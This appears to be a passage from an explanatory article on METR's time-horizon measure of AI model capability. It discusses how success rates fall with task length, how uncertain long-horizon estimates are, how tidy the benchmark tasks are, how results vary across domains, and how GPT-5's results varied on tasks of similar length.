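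This curve falls gradually, whereas a wing loses lift abruptly beyond its stall limit. Any boundary therefore depends on how much failure the user accepts. Someone who can tolerate a 50% failure rate can use the model for 16-hour tasks, while someone who needs 99% success would have to keep to tasks shorter than a few minutes.

The last row is also very uncertain. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3, the curve would be flatter and the task length for 99% success would fall to about a minute and a half. METR gives no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

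The measurements seem fairly stable for less capable models. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. As of August 2026, METR had added no models to its chart after Mythos Preview.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The human times come from people new to the project, who are often slower than someone who already knows it. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

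Results from software don't transfer directly to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. The horizons grew in a similar way but differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a three-hour limit for programming is a poor guide to the length of legal or medical tasks the same model can handle.

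Even within software, task length leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If each of these tasks had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all six runs would give the same result on only about 3% of them. They actually did so on about two thirds, so some property other than length must often determine whether the model succeeds. This supports the ADeLe Team's objection that a single dimension predicts too little. It also suggests that the model's competence region has sharper edges than the curve shows, because the curve averages over very different tasks of the same length.

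Retrying the tasks that GPT-5 always failed would probably not help. A company that regularly gives a model the same kind of two-hour task could learn more from a few trial runs on that task than from the model's time horizon. Those trials would reveal less about a different task, even one that takes a person just as long.
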